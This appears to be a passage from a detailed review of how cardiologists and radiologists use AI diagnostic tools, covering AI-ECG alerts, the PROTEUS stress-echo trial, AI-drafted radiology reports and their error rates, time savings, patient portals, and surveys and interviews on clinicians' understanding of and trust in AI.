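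That yield is more than twice the one in Taipei, but a positive result means something different. According to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, EchoNext counts any of several conditions as structural heart disease, including an ejection fraction of 45% or less, a heart wall at least 1.3 cm thick, a moderately or severely diseased valve, and high pressure in the lung arteries. Grouping conditions raises the yield because more people have at least one of them than have any particular one. A cardiologist explaining the alert to a patient would want the yield for each condition, since a slightly thickened wall and a failing ventricle have very different consequences.

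The newest figures on how cardiologists perform with this kind of tool also come from EchoNext. Thirteen cardiologists assessed ECGs for structural heart disease in 3,200 reviews, half with the AI's result and half without. They were right in 64% of reviews without AI and 69% with it. The AI alone was right in 77%.

The cardiologists thus gained five of the 13 points they could have gained by copying the AI. Like the radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays, they seem to have given it too little weight. The cardiologists had even less reason to trust their own view, because a human can see so little of what the model detects in the tracing. A cardiologist who lowers her estimate because the ECG looks ordinary to her is treating her own failure to see the disease as evidence against it.

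JUCM, an urgent care journal, notes that the comparison used ECGs alone, without the patient's history or a physical examination. A cardiologist who has met the patient may have evidence from these that the model never had, so the comparison doesn't show that she should copy the AI.

One patient's case shows how the alert is meant to work. A 45-year-old man came to a New York emergency department with breathlessness after exposure to wildfire smoke. His chest X-ray was normal, and doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home. EchoNext had flagged his ECG as part of a trial called SAGE, and the alert led to an echocardiogram that revealed advanced heart muscle disease. He had a heart transplant six months later. The hospital chose a case in which the alert was right. The SAGE trial, in eight emergency departments, should give a better idea of how often the alert is right and whether it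 helps patients.

The developers have a financial interest in the results. Elias founded a company to build on EchoNext, and NewYork-Presbyterian has invested in the company. Clinicians elsewhere can already submit an ECG to the tool through OpenEvidence, an online platform for doctors. They may not get the same three-quarters yield, because their patients may be healthier, and some clinicians may submit ECGs only from patients they were already worried about.

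A prediction of a future rhythm disorder is even harder to confirm than a finding that the heart is weak now, which an echocardiogram can check immediately. A positive prediction can justify monitoring, but if a heart monitor records nothing unusual for two weeks, the prediction may have been wrong or the disorder may not have appeared yet.

Even the yield of monitoring can mislead if it is counted only among patients who accept testing, since they may differ from those who decline. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial of software that searched patients' medical records, rather than ECGs, for likely atrial fibrillation. Among high-risk patients who accepted testing, 9.4% had atrial fibrillation or a related disorder, compared with 4.9% of high-risk patients under usual care. Among everyone offered testing, the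 figure was 5.6%, and the difference from usual care could easily be due to chance.

### Stress echocardiograms

A stress echocardiogram films the heart at rest and again during exercise or after a drug that makes it work harder. If part of the heart wall moves less well under stress, a narrowed coronary artery may be reducing its blood supply. EchoGo Pro, a program from the British company Ultromics, reports only whether the risk of severe coronary disease is high or low. The cardiologist can check the wall's movement on the film, but she can't see how the program reached its rating.

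The *PROTEUS* trial (2024) tested the program at 20 British centres. It randomly assigned 2,341 patients to decisions made with or without the AI report, and examined whether doctors sent the right patients for angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the coronary arteries. The trial counted a referral as right if the patient had severe disease that needed a procedure to restore blood flow, and a decision not to refer as wrong if the patient had an acute coronary event within six months.

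The trial aimed to show that decisions with AI were not appreciably worse than those without it, which meant ruling out a fall of more than 0.05 in the AUC. The AUC was 0.63 with AI and 0.55 without, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.22 to 0.39. The trial therefore did not rule out such a fall, and the AI could have made decisions considerably better or considerably worse.

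There were too few referrals to support further conclusions. According to Medicom, the researchers had expected doctors to refer 15% of patients, but doctors referred only 85 in the whole trial. Clinical Trials Arena's *Ultromics’s EchoGo misses primary endpoint in heart disease trial* reports that 34 of 49 referrals were right with AI and 27 of 36 without it.

The researchers suggest that AI may help centres that perform few of these tests. At those centres, the AUC was 0.58 with AI and 0.33 without, though this difference too could be due to chance. An AUC of 0.33 is worse than a coin toss, and is more likely to reflect a few unlucky cases than the doctors' real ability. The European Society of Cardiology's *PROTEUS Trial suggests AI for heart scans may benefit decision making* (2024) discloses that two of the researchers founded Ultromics and hold shares in it.

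### How often the software and the cardiologist agreed

Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, went back to the 854 PROTEUS patients whose doctors had the AI report and compared the doctors' readings with the AI's.

| Clinician's reading | AI: high risk | AI: low risk | AI rejected the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 77 | 38 |
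| Negative | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The headline figure of 60% agreement (512 of 854 cases) counts the 222 scans that the software rejected for poor image quality as disagreements. Agreement was 81% among the 632 scans it accepted, and 82% among the 625 of those for which the clinician also reached a conclusion.

Even 82% agreement is weak evidence about the software, because most patients had a negative result. A program that rated every scan low risk would have agreed with the clinicians on 510 of the 625, only two fewer than EchoGo Pro. Agreement on positive results was much poorer. Clinicians called 115 scans positive and the software rated 74 as high risk, but only 38 scans were in both groups.

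The clinicians also had the AI report available, so some may have changed their reading to match it, and independent readings might have agreed less. The table also does not show which readings were correct. The clinicians were looking for part of the heart wall that moved poorly under stress, while the software estimated whether an artery was at least 70% blocked, and a patient can have one without the other. If a positive result from either the clinicians or the software had counted as a diagnosis, the number of positive patients would have risen from 153 to 189. Further testing would be needed to find out how many of the extra 36 had coronary disease.

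The software and clinicians disagreed more often about patients with high blood pressure, diabetes or known coronary disease. Mahdavi and colleagues attribute this to the software's reliance on images alone, when clinicians also know the patient's history. Part of the reason may simply be that most disagreements were about scans that clinicians had called positive, and patients with these conditions probably have more positive scans.

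The software rejected scans from 26% of patients, giving no answer for them, while clinicians found only 1% of scans inconclusive. It rejected men's scans more often than women's. A rejection is no reason for worry or reassurance, since clinicians called similar shares of the rejected and accepted scans positive (17% and 18%).

Mahdavi and colleagues also surveyed 61 British consultant cardiologists about AI in general, not EchoGo Pro. They asked how confident the cardiologists would need to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action when an AI contradicted it. The average answer was 69% if the cardiologist had diagnosed coronary disease and the AI had not, and 65% if only the AI had. Experience made no clear difference. In the first situation, cardiologists who trusted AI more said they would need more confidence in their own diagnosis, by about eight percentage points for each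 step on a five-point scale of trust.

A fixed threshold for overruling the AI is a poor rule because the right threshold depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose a cardiologist is 69% sure that a patient has coronary disease, but the AI's result is negative. If that result has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and rests on evidence independent of hers, the probability of disease falls to 53%. With a ratio of 0.1, it falls to 18%. Overruling the AI may be reasonable in the first case but hardly in the second. The survey question included no accuracy figures, so the cardiologists could not have made that distinction.

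Most said they would respond to a disagreement by ordering more tests, asking a colleague or reviewing the patient's records. This protects patients from a hasty change of mind in either direction, but it can lead to more testing. The two readings conflicted for 113 of the 625 patients with conclusive results, so a cardiologist who ordered another test after every disagreement would do so for 18% of them.

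## How AI findings enter the signed report

The referring doctor usually acts on the signed report, regardless of what the software displayed. In some systems, the radiologist or cardiologist types or dictates an AI finding into the report, as she would her own. In others, the software fills in part of the report or drafts all of it, and she corrects that text.

### From the software to the report

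*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI findings enter chest X-ray reports at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. Lunit's software checks each image for ten findings, such as a nodule or fluid around the lung. The reporting screen shows each suspected finding as a tag with a heatmap and a probability. The radiologist accepts or rejects each tag, and the program puts the accepted findings into a structured template. The radiologist then types in anything outside the software's list, such as a catheter or a bone lesion.

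Ultrasound software can supply measurements for the report in much the same way. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* advises sonographers to treat every automatic measurement as preliminary. They should check that the software measured between the right points and at the right moment of the heartbeat, and that the value is plausible. In the United States a physician then signs the report, while in Britain suitably trained sonographers can sign some reports themselves. An ejection fraction that nobody checked looks the same in the finished report as one a cardiologist traced by hand.

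A mark that the radiologist rejected can also remain in the image archive, even if her report doesn't mention it.

Hospitals also have to decide who sees an AI result first. *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 clinical staff about software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. Up to 3% of these tubes end up in the airways, where they can cause serious harm, so there is a case for alerting the ward directly. The interviews revealed trade-offs in choosing who would use the software and at what stage of the workflow. Thieme and colleagues propose building the AI result into safety checks that staff already carry out, so that it doesn't add another verification task.

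### When the reader and the software disagree

Radiologists often disagree with the software when it suggests many findings. The eight radiologists in Singapore removed at least one suggested finding from 492 of 1,054 X-rays (46.7%). They added an unflagged finding to only 33 (3.1%).

A radiologist who rejects an AI finding can leave it out of the report. That keeps the report short, but a referring doctor who sees the AI's mark on the images cannot tell whether the radiologist considered it or overlooked it.

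The radiologist can instead record the disagreement, for example by writing that the software marked a nodule but she thinks it is the end of a rib. This answers the referring doctor's question and helps whoever reads the patient's next X-ray. But if the Singapore radiologists had done this for every tag they rejected, nearly half of their reports would have had such a note, and the few important ones would have been hard to spot.

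An existing rule could limit these notes. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, the American Institute of Ultrasound in Medicine expects the final report to document any significant discrepancy from the preliminary one. It's unclear whether an AI output counts as a preliminary report. If it does, the reader would have to mention rejecting an AI finding of a tumour, but not one of a speck of old scarring.

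A second opinion or another test makes more sense when the reader is unsure than when she is confident the software is wrong. The German screening programme sends disputed mammograms to a consensus conference. A cardiologist who orders an echocardiogram because of an AI-ECG alert should mention the alert in the request, because otherwise the next doctor sees a normal-looking ECG and no reason for the test.

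Professional advice covers more than recording disagreements. The review for sonographers recommends documenting when and how AI contributed to an examination, and Brady and colleagues want patients to know when AI is in use. A standard line such as "AI software was used" would meet the second recommendation, but it omits which program the reader used, what it found and whether the reader agreed. The version number is also worth recording, since updates can change the scores.

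Nobody appears to have published figures on how often signed reports mention AI or record disagreement with it. A hospital could measure both by searching its own reports.

### How software drafts a report

Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago, built its own program to draft reports for every kind of plain X-ray. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, explain how it works:

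1. When the X-ray is finished, a server receives the images and some clinical details from the patient's electronic record.
2. The program arranges the images in a square, with the new ones on the right and those from one earlier examination on the left.
3. An image network converts the square into numbers that represent its visual features.
4. A small language model uses those numbers to write the report. It also receives the reason for the examination, the type of X-ray, the time since the earlier one and the name of the radiologist.
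5. The draft appears as a template in the radiologist's usual reporting program. She can select it, edit the text and sign.

The model takes about three seconds to draft the report. Giving it the radiologist's name presumably lets it imitate her usual phrasing. That should reduce editing, but it also makes the draft read like something she wrote herself.

Other programs do less. Some only grade a fixed list of findings and fill in a form. Others draft the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report, from findings that the radiologist has written down. These may never process the image, in which case they can't detect a finding that the radiologist missed. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, found that most published applications keep AI in an assisting role, such as filling in templates or standardising terms.

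### How much time drafts save

Huang and colleagues followed radiologists in routine work between November 2023 and April 2024. They compared 11,980 reports that began as AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written shortly before they first used the drafting program. Average documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, a saving of 29 seconds (15.5%), with a margin of error of about 21 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no such change over the period.

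The researchers put the total saving at just over 63 hours, or about 19 seconds a report. The radiologists who used the drafts most often therefore probably saved less time per report than the average radiologist did. The radiologists also chose when to select the template, so if they selected it more often for simple X-rays, the true saving is even smaller.

They edited the drafts heavily, adding, deleting or replacing a median of 31 words for every 100 in the draft for chest X-rays, and 63 for other X-rays. Even so, the researchers found no sign that drafts saved less time on the other X-rays.

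Part of the time saving that studies credit to AI may come from the report template. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, separated the effect of the template from that of AI. Six residents and two medical students at Aachen's university hospital reported 35 chest X-rays of intensive care patients in three ways. The table gives their agreement with a panel of six radiologists as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

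| How the reader reported | Time per X-ray | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 88 seconds | 0.58 |
| Empty template | 37 seconds | 0.60 |
| Template filled in by AI | 25 seconds | 0.71 |

The template alone accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved. Among the more experienced readers, the additional time saved with AI was not statistically significant. AI did improve accuracy, which the template alone hardly changed.

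The AI's entries agreed with the panel better (0.81) than the reports did after readers had edited them. On balance, the readers' corrections made the reports less accurate, which looks more like automation neglect than the critical engagement that Khoobi and colleagues infer. The researchers had told the readers that the AI was a work in progress, and six readers reported low trust in it, according to EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*. The AI may also have had an advantage because it had learned from the same hospital's reports and so perhaps picked up local grading habits.

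The Singapore radiologists used a template and AI together, and their median time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. The researchers timed the two sessions with different computer systems, the first apparently in whole minutes. The AI session also came second and used the same X-rays. The average turnaround fell from 876 to 82 minutes, but this counts from the start of a reading session, so it doesn't measure how long patients waited.

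A fixed reading order also affects another widely cited result. In *Enhancing Radiology Efficiency with Generative AI in Chest Radiography*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays first without AI and then with AI drafts, and reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that sensitivity also rose for several findings, and that the study's corresponding author worked for the developer.

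CT scans take longer to report, so AI could save more time on them. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported spending 26 minutes on a scan without AI and 13 with it. They also said the AI found nothing they had missed, but the assessment recorded only their impressions and did not test this claim.

Other studies report smaller time savings, or none. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, one radiologist wrote 27% faster with AI, the second 11% faster and the third 9% slower. The overall saving of 8% could be due to chance. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists took 18.3 seconds to edit impressions drafted by a model, compared with 12.2 seconds for the human baseline, and changed about twice as many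 words.

Time savings of half or more come from studies in which readers estimated their own savings or always did the AI session last. The Northwestern figure of about 15% is safer to rely on for routine work, although it comes from one institution and a model that is now old.

### Errors before and after the reader's review

Draft quality depends greatly on the program. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* tested five programs on more than 1,400 emergency X-rays in 2026. The table shows how many reports contained a hallucination (a finding with no basis in the image) and how many the reviewers considered clearly written.

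| Author of the report | Contained a hallucination | Clearly written |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 88.0% |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 88.4% |

The fifth program, MAIRA-2, invented findings in 17.4% of its reports. Lingshu and MedVersa did so in about 11% of theirs, yet the reviewers considered their language clearer than the radiologists'. A reader therefore can't judge whether a draft is reliable by how clearly it is written.

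Error rates also depend on whether researchers count sentences or whole reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), 97.4% of the sentences in AI drafts were free of errors, but 12.3% of the drafts contained at least one wrong sentence. The radiologists' original reports were only slightly better, with 97.7% of sentences free of errors and at least one wrong sentence in 11.0% of reports.

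AI-drafted reports can be about as acceptable as human reports and still need revision. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a South Korean evaluation in which thoracic radiologists accepted 88.4% of AI reports under the standard criterion, a rate similar to that of human reports. Fewer AI reports were fit to use without any revision. The AI reports included more of the abnormalities that needed referral, but also more false alarms. Most of the radiologists surveyed did not think the AI reports were reliable enough to replace human ones.

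These figures describe drafts that no reader has corrected. Huang and colleagues at Northwestern have the best evidence on the errors that remain after correction. Radiologists there reviewed 800 finished reports, half of them written before the program was introduced, without knowing which had started as AI drafts. The AI-assisted reports did not differ significantly from the others in clinical accuracy (p = 0.41), and omissions were no more common in them.

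That is reassuring about frequent errors but gives little information about rare ones. If 2% of reports contained a critical error without drafts and 3% with them, the two groups of 400 would contain 8 and 12 such reports, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The researchers also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to a signed report. There were 16 before the program and 17 with it, but an error leads to an addendum only if somebody notices it.

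*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested readers' vigilance more directly. GPT-4 wrote draft reports for 20 chest CT scans and inserted one to three errors into half of the drafts. Three readers edited either one of these drafts or a standard template for a normal scan. Their median time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 seconds with the AI draft. An independent radiologist found about 8 clinically significant errors in the 30 reports that began as AI drafts and 11 in the 29 that began as templates.

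The experiment found too few errors to rule out that drafts make reports worse. The paper also doesn't say how many of the planted errors the readers left in, which would have been its most useful result. Four of the researchers work part-time for a company that develops radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it.

In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists wrote somewhat better reports with AI drafts than without them. Expert reviewers gave the AI-assisted reports an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those written without AI. In the preprint, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), at least three experts preferred the AI-assisted version in 52.7% of comparisons. A senior radiologist revised the juniors' reports before the hospital issued them, so these results don't measure the quality of the reports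 that patients' doctors received.

Evidence from the wider literature is weaker. Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed 101 studies of AI-written medical reports and judged none to be at low risk of bias. Only 36 measured anything of direct clinical interest, such as errors, acceptance by experts or time. Of the 68 technical studies, 66 were at high risk of bias because of how they handled failed drafts. If researchers leave out cases in which a program produced nothing usable, its error rate will look too low.

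### Checking a sentence instead of a score

A reader who sees a score has one number to weigh against her own opinion. A draft report lists many findings, most of them normal, and she has to check each one against the image and look for anything the draft leaves out.

When the AI misses a finding, the radiologist has nothing in the draft to check. The reporting screen that Acosta and colleagues built highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, right or wrong, but it couldn't highlight one that was missing. In Aachen's template, "none" was the default for each finding, so an abnormality that the AI had missed looked the same as an empty field. In Singapore, radiologists spent a median of 12 seconds on X-rays that the software had classed as normal, so they typically had about that long to notice anything it had missed.

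The Singapore radiologists removed findings from 15 times as many X-rays as they added findings to. They may have been better at spotting false statements than omissions, as doctors seemed to be when they corrected automatic ECG reports. But the software may also have raised many false alarms and missed very little. Sridharan and colleagues did not assess accuracy, so their study can't distinguish these explanations.

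A draft's wording can also hide uncertainty. A program may assign a 55% probability to one finding and 95% to another, yet describe both with the same flat sentence. The Northwestern researchers, for example, used the drafts to search for unexpected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that needed urgent attention. The system caught 24 of 33 cases. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, whereas the draft ruled out a significant one. That statement might have led a radiologist to dismiss a faint line at the edge of the lung.

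In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a radiologist audited 100 draft reports from a program called RadVLM and found stock sentences, findings on the wrong side of the body, and errors in negation or certainty. Dropping one word can turn "no fracture" into "fracture", and a reader can easily miss the change. The audit had only one reviewer, so it shows which errors to look for but not how common they are.

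Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. An experiment could test it by showing different readers the same AI finding as a score, a tag, a cautious sentence or a confident one, and making the finding wrong in some cases. Including equal numbers of omissions and false statements would also show which kind of error readers more often fail to correct.

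Radiologists seem to accept more AI drafts as they get used to them. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. Their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The researchers saw this as a sign of growing confidence, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether that confidence was justified.

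Signing a draft without changes also saves the most time, which puts departments in an awkward position. Eun Kyoung Hong, who led that work, told RSNA that reviewing and revising a report can be as burdensome as writing one.

A second program could check the text before the radiologist signs. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, one language model checked a report in 12 seconds, compared with 109 seconds for the fastest radiologist. But Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) obtained poor results with two older models in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*. As *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* acknowledges, a checker that reads only the text can't detect errors that require looking at the image. It may flag a report that mentions the left lung in the findings and the right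 in the conclusion, but it can't detect that the draft left out a tumour.

### What patients see

American patients can often read their imaging report online as soon as it is ready, sometimes before their doctor has called. AuntMinnie's *Race, education affect perceptions of mammography reports* links this to the 21st Century Cures Act, which gives patients quick access to their records. RT Medical, an imaging software company, cites figures in which the median time before patients first looked at a result fell from about 77 hours to 6.

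If the portal also includes the AI result, a patient may learn that the software and the radiologist disagreed. EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* reports a Milan study of 600 women who had come for a mammogram. Each woman imagined receiving one of four results: a radiologist's report alone, a report the AI agreed with, a report it disagreed with, or a report it disagreed with plus an explanatory note. When the AI disagreed without explanation, average trust in the radiologist was 73.0 out of 100, compared with 90.1 for the radiologist's report alone, and 58% of women felt anxious, compared with 16%.

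The women were reacting to an invented result, and a real one might worry them more. Michael Bernstein, whose team ran the lung cancer experiment with kept and deleted AI results, said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that his group had also studied whether AI reports in patient portals would lead women to seek a second opinion after a mammogram. He gave no results in the interview.

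Such disagreements would be common in breast screening. If a patient portal had displayed the scores from the Swedish MASAI trial, at least one woman in 20 in the AI group would have seen a normal report next to an AI score of 10 out of 10. An explanation would have to include how rarely a 10 means cancer, because patients are even less likely than radiologists to know that.

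## Surveys and interviews on what clinicians understand

*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 review, found 76 studies that assessed physicians' knowledge of AI. Sixty-six of them asked physicians to rate their own knowledge, and the other ten tested it with questions about how AI is defined and used.

### What readers say they know

The largest recent survey of cardiologists appears to be *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* (Bouali, Domart and colleagues, 2026). It collected 756 responses, 440 of them from cardiologists and cardiology residents (about 6% of those in France). Only 7.8% of all respondents had formal training in AI, although 63% used it at least occasionally. The researchers advertised the survey through professional societies, newsletters, social media and congresses, so the response rate is unknown. The median age was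 37, and Bouali and colleagues suspect that digital recruitment favoured people who already liked technology.

For *A Survey on Perspectives Toward Artificial Intelligence Among Italian Interventional Cardiologists*, Biondi-Zoccai, Biondi-Zoccai and colleagues sent 5,636 invitations in July 2026 and received 129 responses (2.3%). Forty respondents rated their familiarity with AI as good or high, while 64 reported good or high trust in it, so at least 24 trusted AI without rating their familiarity that highly. Such trust may be reasonable if the tools are well tested. But the survey asked about AI in general, and the respondents used it mainly for research and education, so their trust may have come from tools that never process a patient's scan.

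The largest surveys of radiologists are older. One from 2019 covered 1,041 radiologists and residents in 54 countries (*Artificial intelligence in radiology education*) and had a response rate of 3.9% (AuntMinnieEurope, *40% of radiologists fear being replaced by AI, survey says*). A European survey in 2022 drew 690 radiologists. Only 185 of them had used AI for diagnosis, and 140 of those 185 considered its results generally reliable.

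Newer surveys are smaller. *Perceptions and attitudes towards AI among trainee and qualified radiologists* (Nciki and Hlabangana, 2025) surveyed 100 people at South African training hospitals. Of these, 78% said they understood the basics of AI and its role in radiology. None used AI in daily practice, 95% had never taken part in AI training, and most knew about it from media reports.

Some radiologists may not know whether they use AI. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a 2026 review, describes a survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy, in which 36% used AI daily, 39% did not and 25% were unsure. Bouali and colleagues also warn that users may not recognise AI built into their clinical software.

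No large survey appears to have asked radiologists or cardiologists what data their AI tools were trained on, what the tools are meant for, how often they are wrong or what their scores mean. General familiarity with AI is a poor measure of this knowledge, because a cardiologist who uses a chatbot every day may still think that a negative AI-ECG result rules out disease.

### What tests show

Self-ratings also depend on the wording of the question. Morton's *U.K. radiographers need boost to explain AI to patients* describes a 2021 survey of 86 British radiographers who report on images, as radiologists do. While 62% agreed that they understood how an AI algorithm makes its decisions, only 29% were confident about explaining those decisions to patients. Explaining a decision to a patient is a separate skill, but the gap suggests that some of the 62% had only a vague understanding.

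Malone, Callens and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the AI readiness gap*, tested knowledge directly, though in radiation oncology, a neighbouring specialty that treats cancer with radiation. They wrote 22 multiple-choice questions that a professional without programming experience should be able to answer. Of the 760 people who began the test, 528 finished. The median score was 16 out of 22 for medical physicists, 12 for radiation oncologists and 9 for radiation therapists, who deliver the treatment.

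The radiation oncologists did best on questions about clinical data, such as bias and how changes in medical practice affect a model. They did poorly on terms from model training, such as "loss function", but these hardly matter to someone who only uses the software. It matters more that most of the radiation oncologists and therapists chose answers that treated a model's prediction as certain when it was only probable.

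In this test, people who rated their knowledge higher scored higher on average, although some who rated it as "none" or "basic" did very well. Length of career made no difference to scores. The results may overstate what radiation oncologists know, because 41% of those who started did not finish, and people with little interest in AI probably never started.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of radiologists or cardiologists on the tools they use, though one would be easy to write. It could ask how many of 100 screened women with a Transpara score of 10 have cancer (about six in the Norwegian data). If a radiologist believed the answer was 90, asking them to rate their own understanding would probably not reveal the mistake.

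Passing such a test would not guarantee good decisions, as the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues showed.

### Interviews in Stockholm, Britain and Thailand

Interviews give clinicians room to explain what they want to know about a tool and why. Three recent sets of interviews covered very different levels of experience with AI:

- Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, interviewed 12 physicians in Stockholm, four of them in cardiology. All of them regularly saw the conventional program's ECG interpretations, but none had used AI-ECG in practice.
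- Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 British clinicians, including five cardiology trainees but no consultant cardiologists. The researchers were developing their own ECG software and showed the clinicians its coloured displays.
- Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who had used AI for chest X-rays daily for four years. They also interviewed ten AI experts.

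The Stockholm interviews therefore record physicians' hopes and worries about AI-ECG, but not how well its users understand it. One physician imagined an ECG at age 22 revealing a raised risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, which is very different from the alerts for a weak heart that doctors in Taipei received. Allgårdh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the questions suggested possible concerns to the physicians. Eight of the 12 physicians were recruited through referrals from the first four, so the group may have shared a similar outlook.

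In all three places, clinicians wanted evidence that the software was accurate. A Stockholm physician also wanted to know when she could rely on it without interpreting the ECG herself or asking a colleague. The British clinicians mostly distrusted their current ECG programs, and several had learned early in their careers to ignore the printed interpretation. They expected future AI to be much better, though they had little experience to base that on.

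After four years of daily use, some of the Thai radiologists still wanted basic performance figures. One asked, "Approximately how accurate is this model, and how much can I trust it?" Others wanted to know its sensitivity and specificity and how it calculated its confidence scores. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians said an AUC alone was not enough. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still a poor tool if its balance of sensitivity and specificity doesn't suit the clinical question.

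The Thai radiologists had filled some of the gap through experience. They knew, for example, that their software wrongly marked nipple shadows, ECG leads and bones as disease, and they checked such marks with extra care. But experience teaches radiologists much less about the disease that the software misses, because nothing on the screen marks it.

Many of the Thai radiologists wanted to form their own opinion before seeing the AI output. Several described looking at the X-ray first, then the AI output, and then returning to any area where their reading differed from the AI's. They wanted to switch the heatmap on and off with a click. The British clinicians also wanted AI on demand, partly because highlighting one part of an ECG could draw attention away from the rest. In Stockholm, the concern was more about who has the final say. One physician wanted the AI result to wait in an inbox,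 like a laboratory result, until a doctor had checked and signed it.

Reading the images before seeing the AI output may protect less than these clinicians expect, since it made little difference in the Milan mammography experiment. The Thai radiologists also described their routine from memory, and the researchers did not watch them read.

The clinicians disagreed most about how much the software should explain. Most of the British clinicians did not mind whether they could understand how an algorithm reached its results, as long as the algorithm was highly accurate. One emergency doctor wanted to know less, because there was already too much information to deal with. The Stockholm physicians were divided. One wanted to know which part of the ECG the algorithm had used, but also compared AI to troponin tests, which doctors use without fully understanding them. The Thai radiologists considered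 heatmaps and confidence scores essential, and some also wanted the software to give reasons for its results.

Differences in the questions may explain part of this disagreement. Someone who imagines a tool with guaranteed accuracy has little need for an explanation, because there are few errors to catch. The Thai radiologists were thinking of real software whose faults they knew. Their interviewers also asked specifically about heatmaps and confidence scores, which probably made both seem more important.

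*An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* (2025) describes a program for monitoring patients after treatment for atrial fibrillation, which cardiologists in Kyoto helped design. The cardiologists had to choose between specific kinds of explanation, and the team kept four of seven proposals: highlighting features of the ECG, comparing the prediction with the patient's earlier ones, comparing the patient with similar patients, and referring to established rules of ECG interpretation. The researchers had previously met strong resistance to a model with 83% sensitivity and 58% specificity, which they attributed partly to the lack of explanations. But such a model wrongly flags 42 of every 100 patients who don't have the outcome it predicts, which is a good reason to distrust it even if its explanations are good.

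An explanation can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. Among the French cardiologists, 64% reported high confidence in AI for treatment decisions, and 84% did so for AI that explained its reasoning. A British doctor said that colouring part of the ECG "automatically adds weight" to the software's conclusion. In the 2022 chest X-ray experiment, participants agreed with diagnoses faster when boxes were shown on the image, even when the diagnoses were wrong.

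### Stated trust and actual behaviour

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had used a tool that detects bleeding inside the skull. About half (50.8%) said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only 3.1% said they trusted it when it disagreed. A radiologist who actually behaved that way would gain almost nothing from the tool, because it can correct her only when they disagree.

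Radiologists in the German screening programme behaved differently, accepting 48% of the alerts that contradicted their first decision. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. Still, a hospital that wants to know how its radiologists respond when AI disagrees with them should look at their decisions as well as ask them.

In the Thai interviews, most participants thought that doctors more often trusted AI too little than too much. But one radiologist had noticed that new graduates tended to accept its output without question, and another said that some doctors were afraid to disagree with it. All 11 radiologists had at least five years' experience, so the interviews included no beginners who could confirm the remark about new graduates. The experiments with wrong advice do support the concern about less experienced readers.

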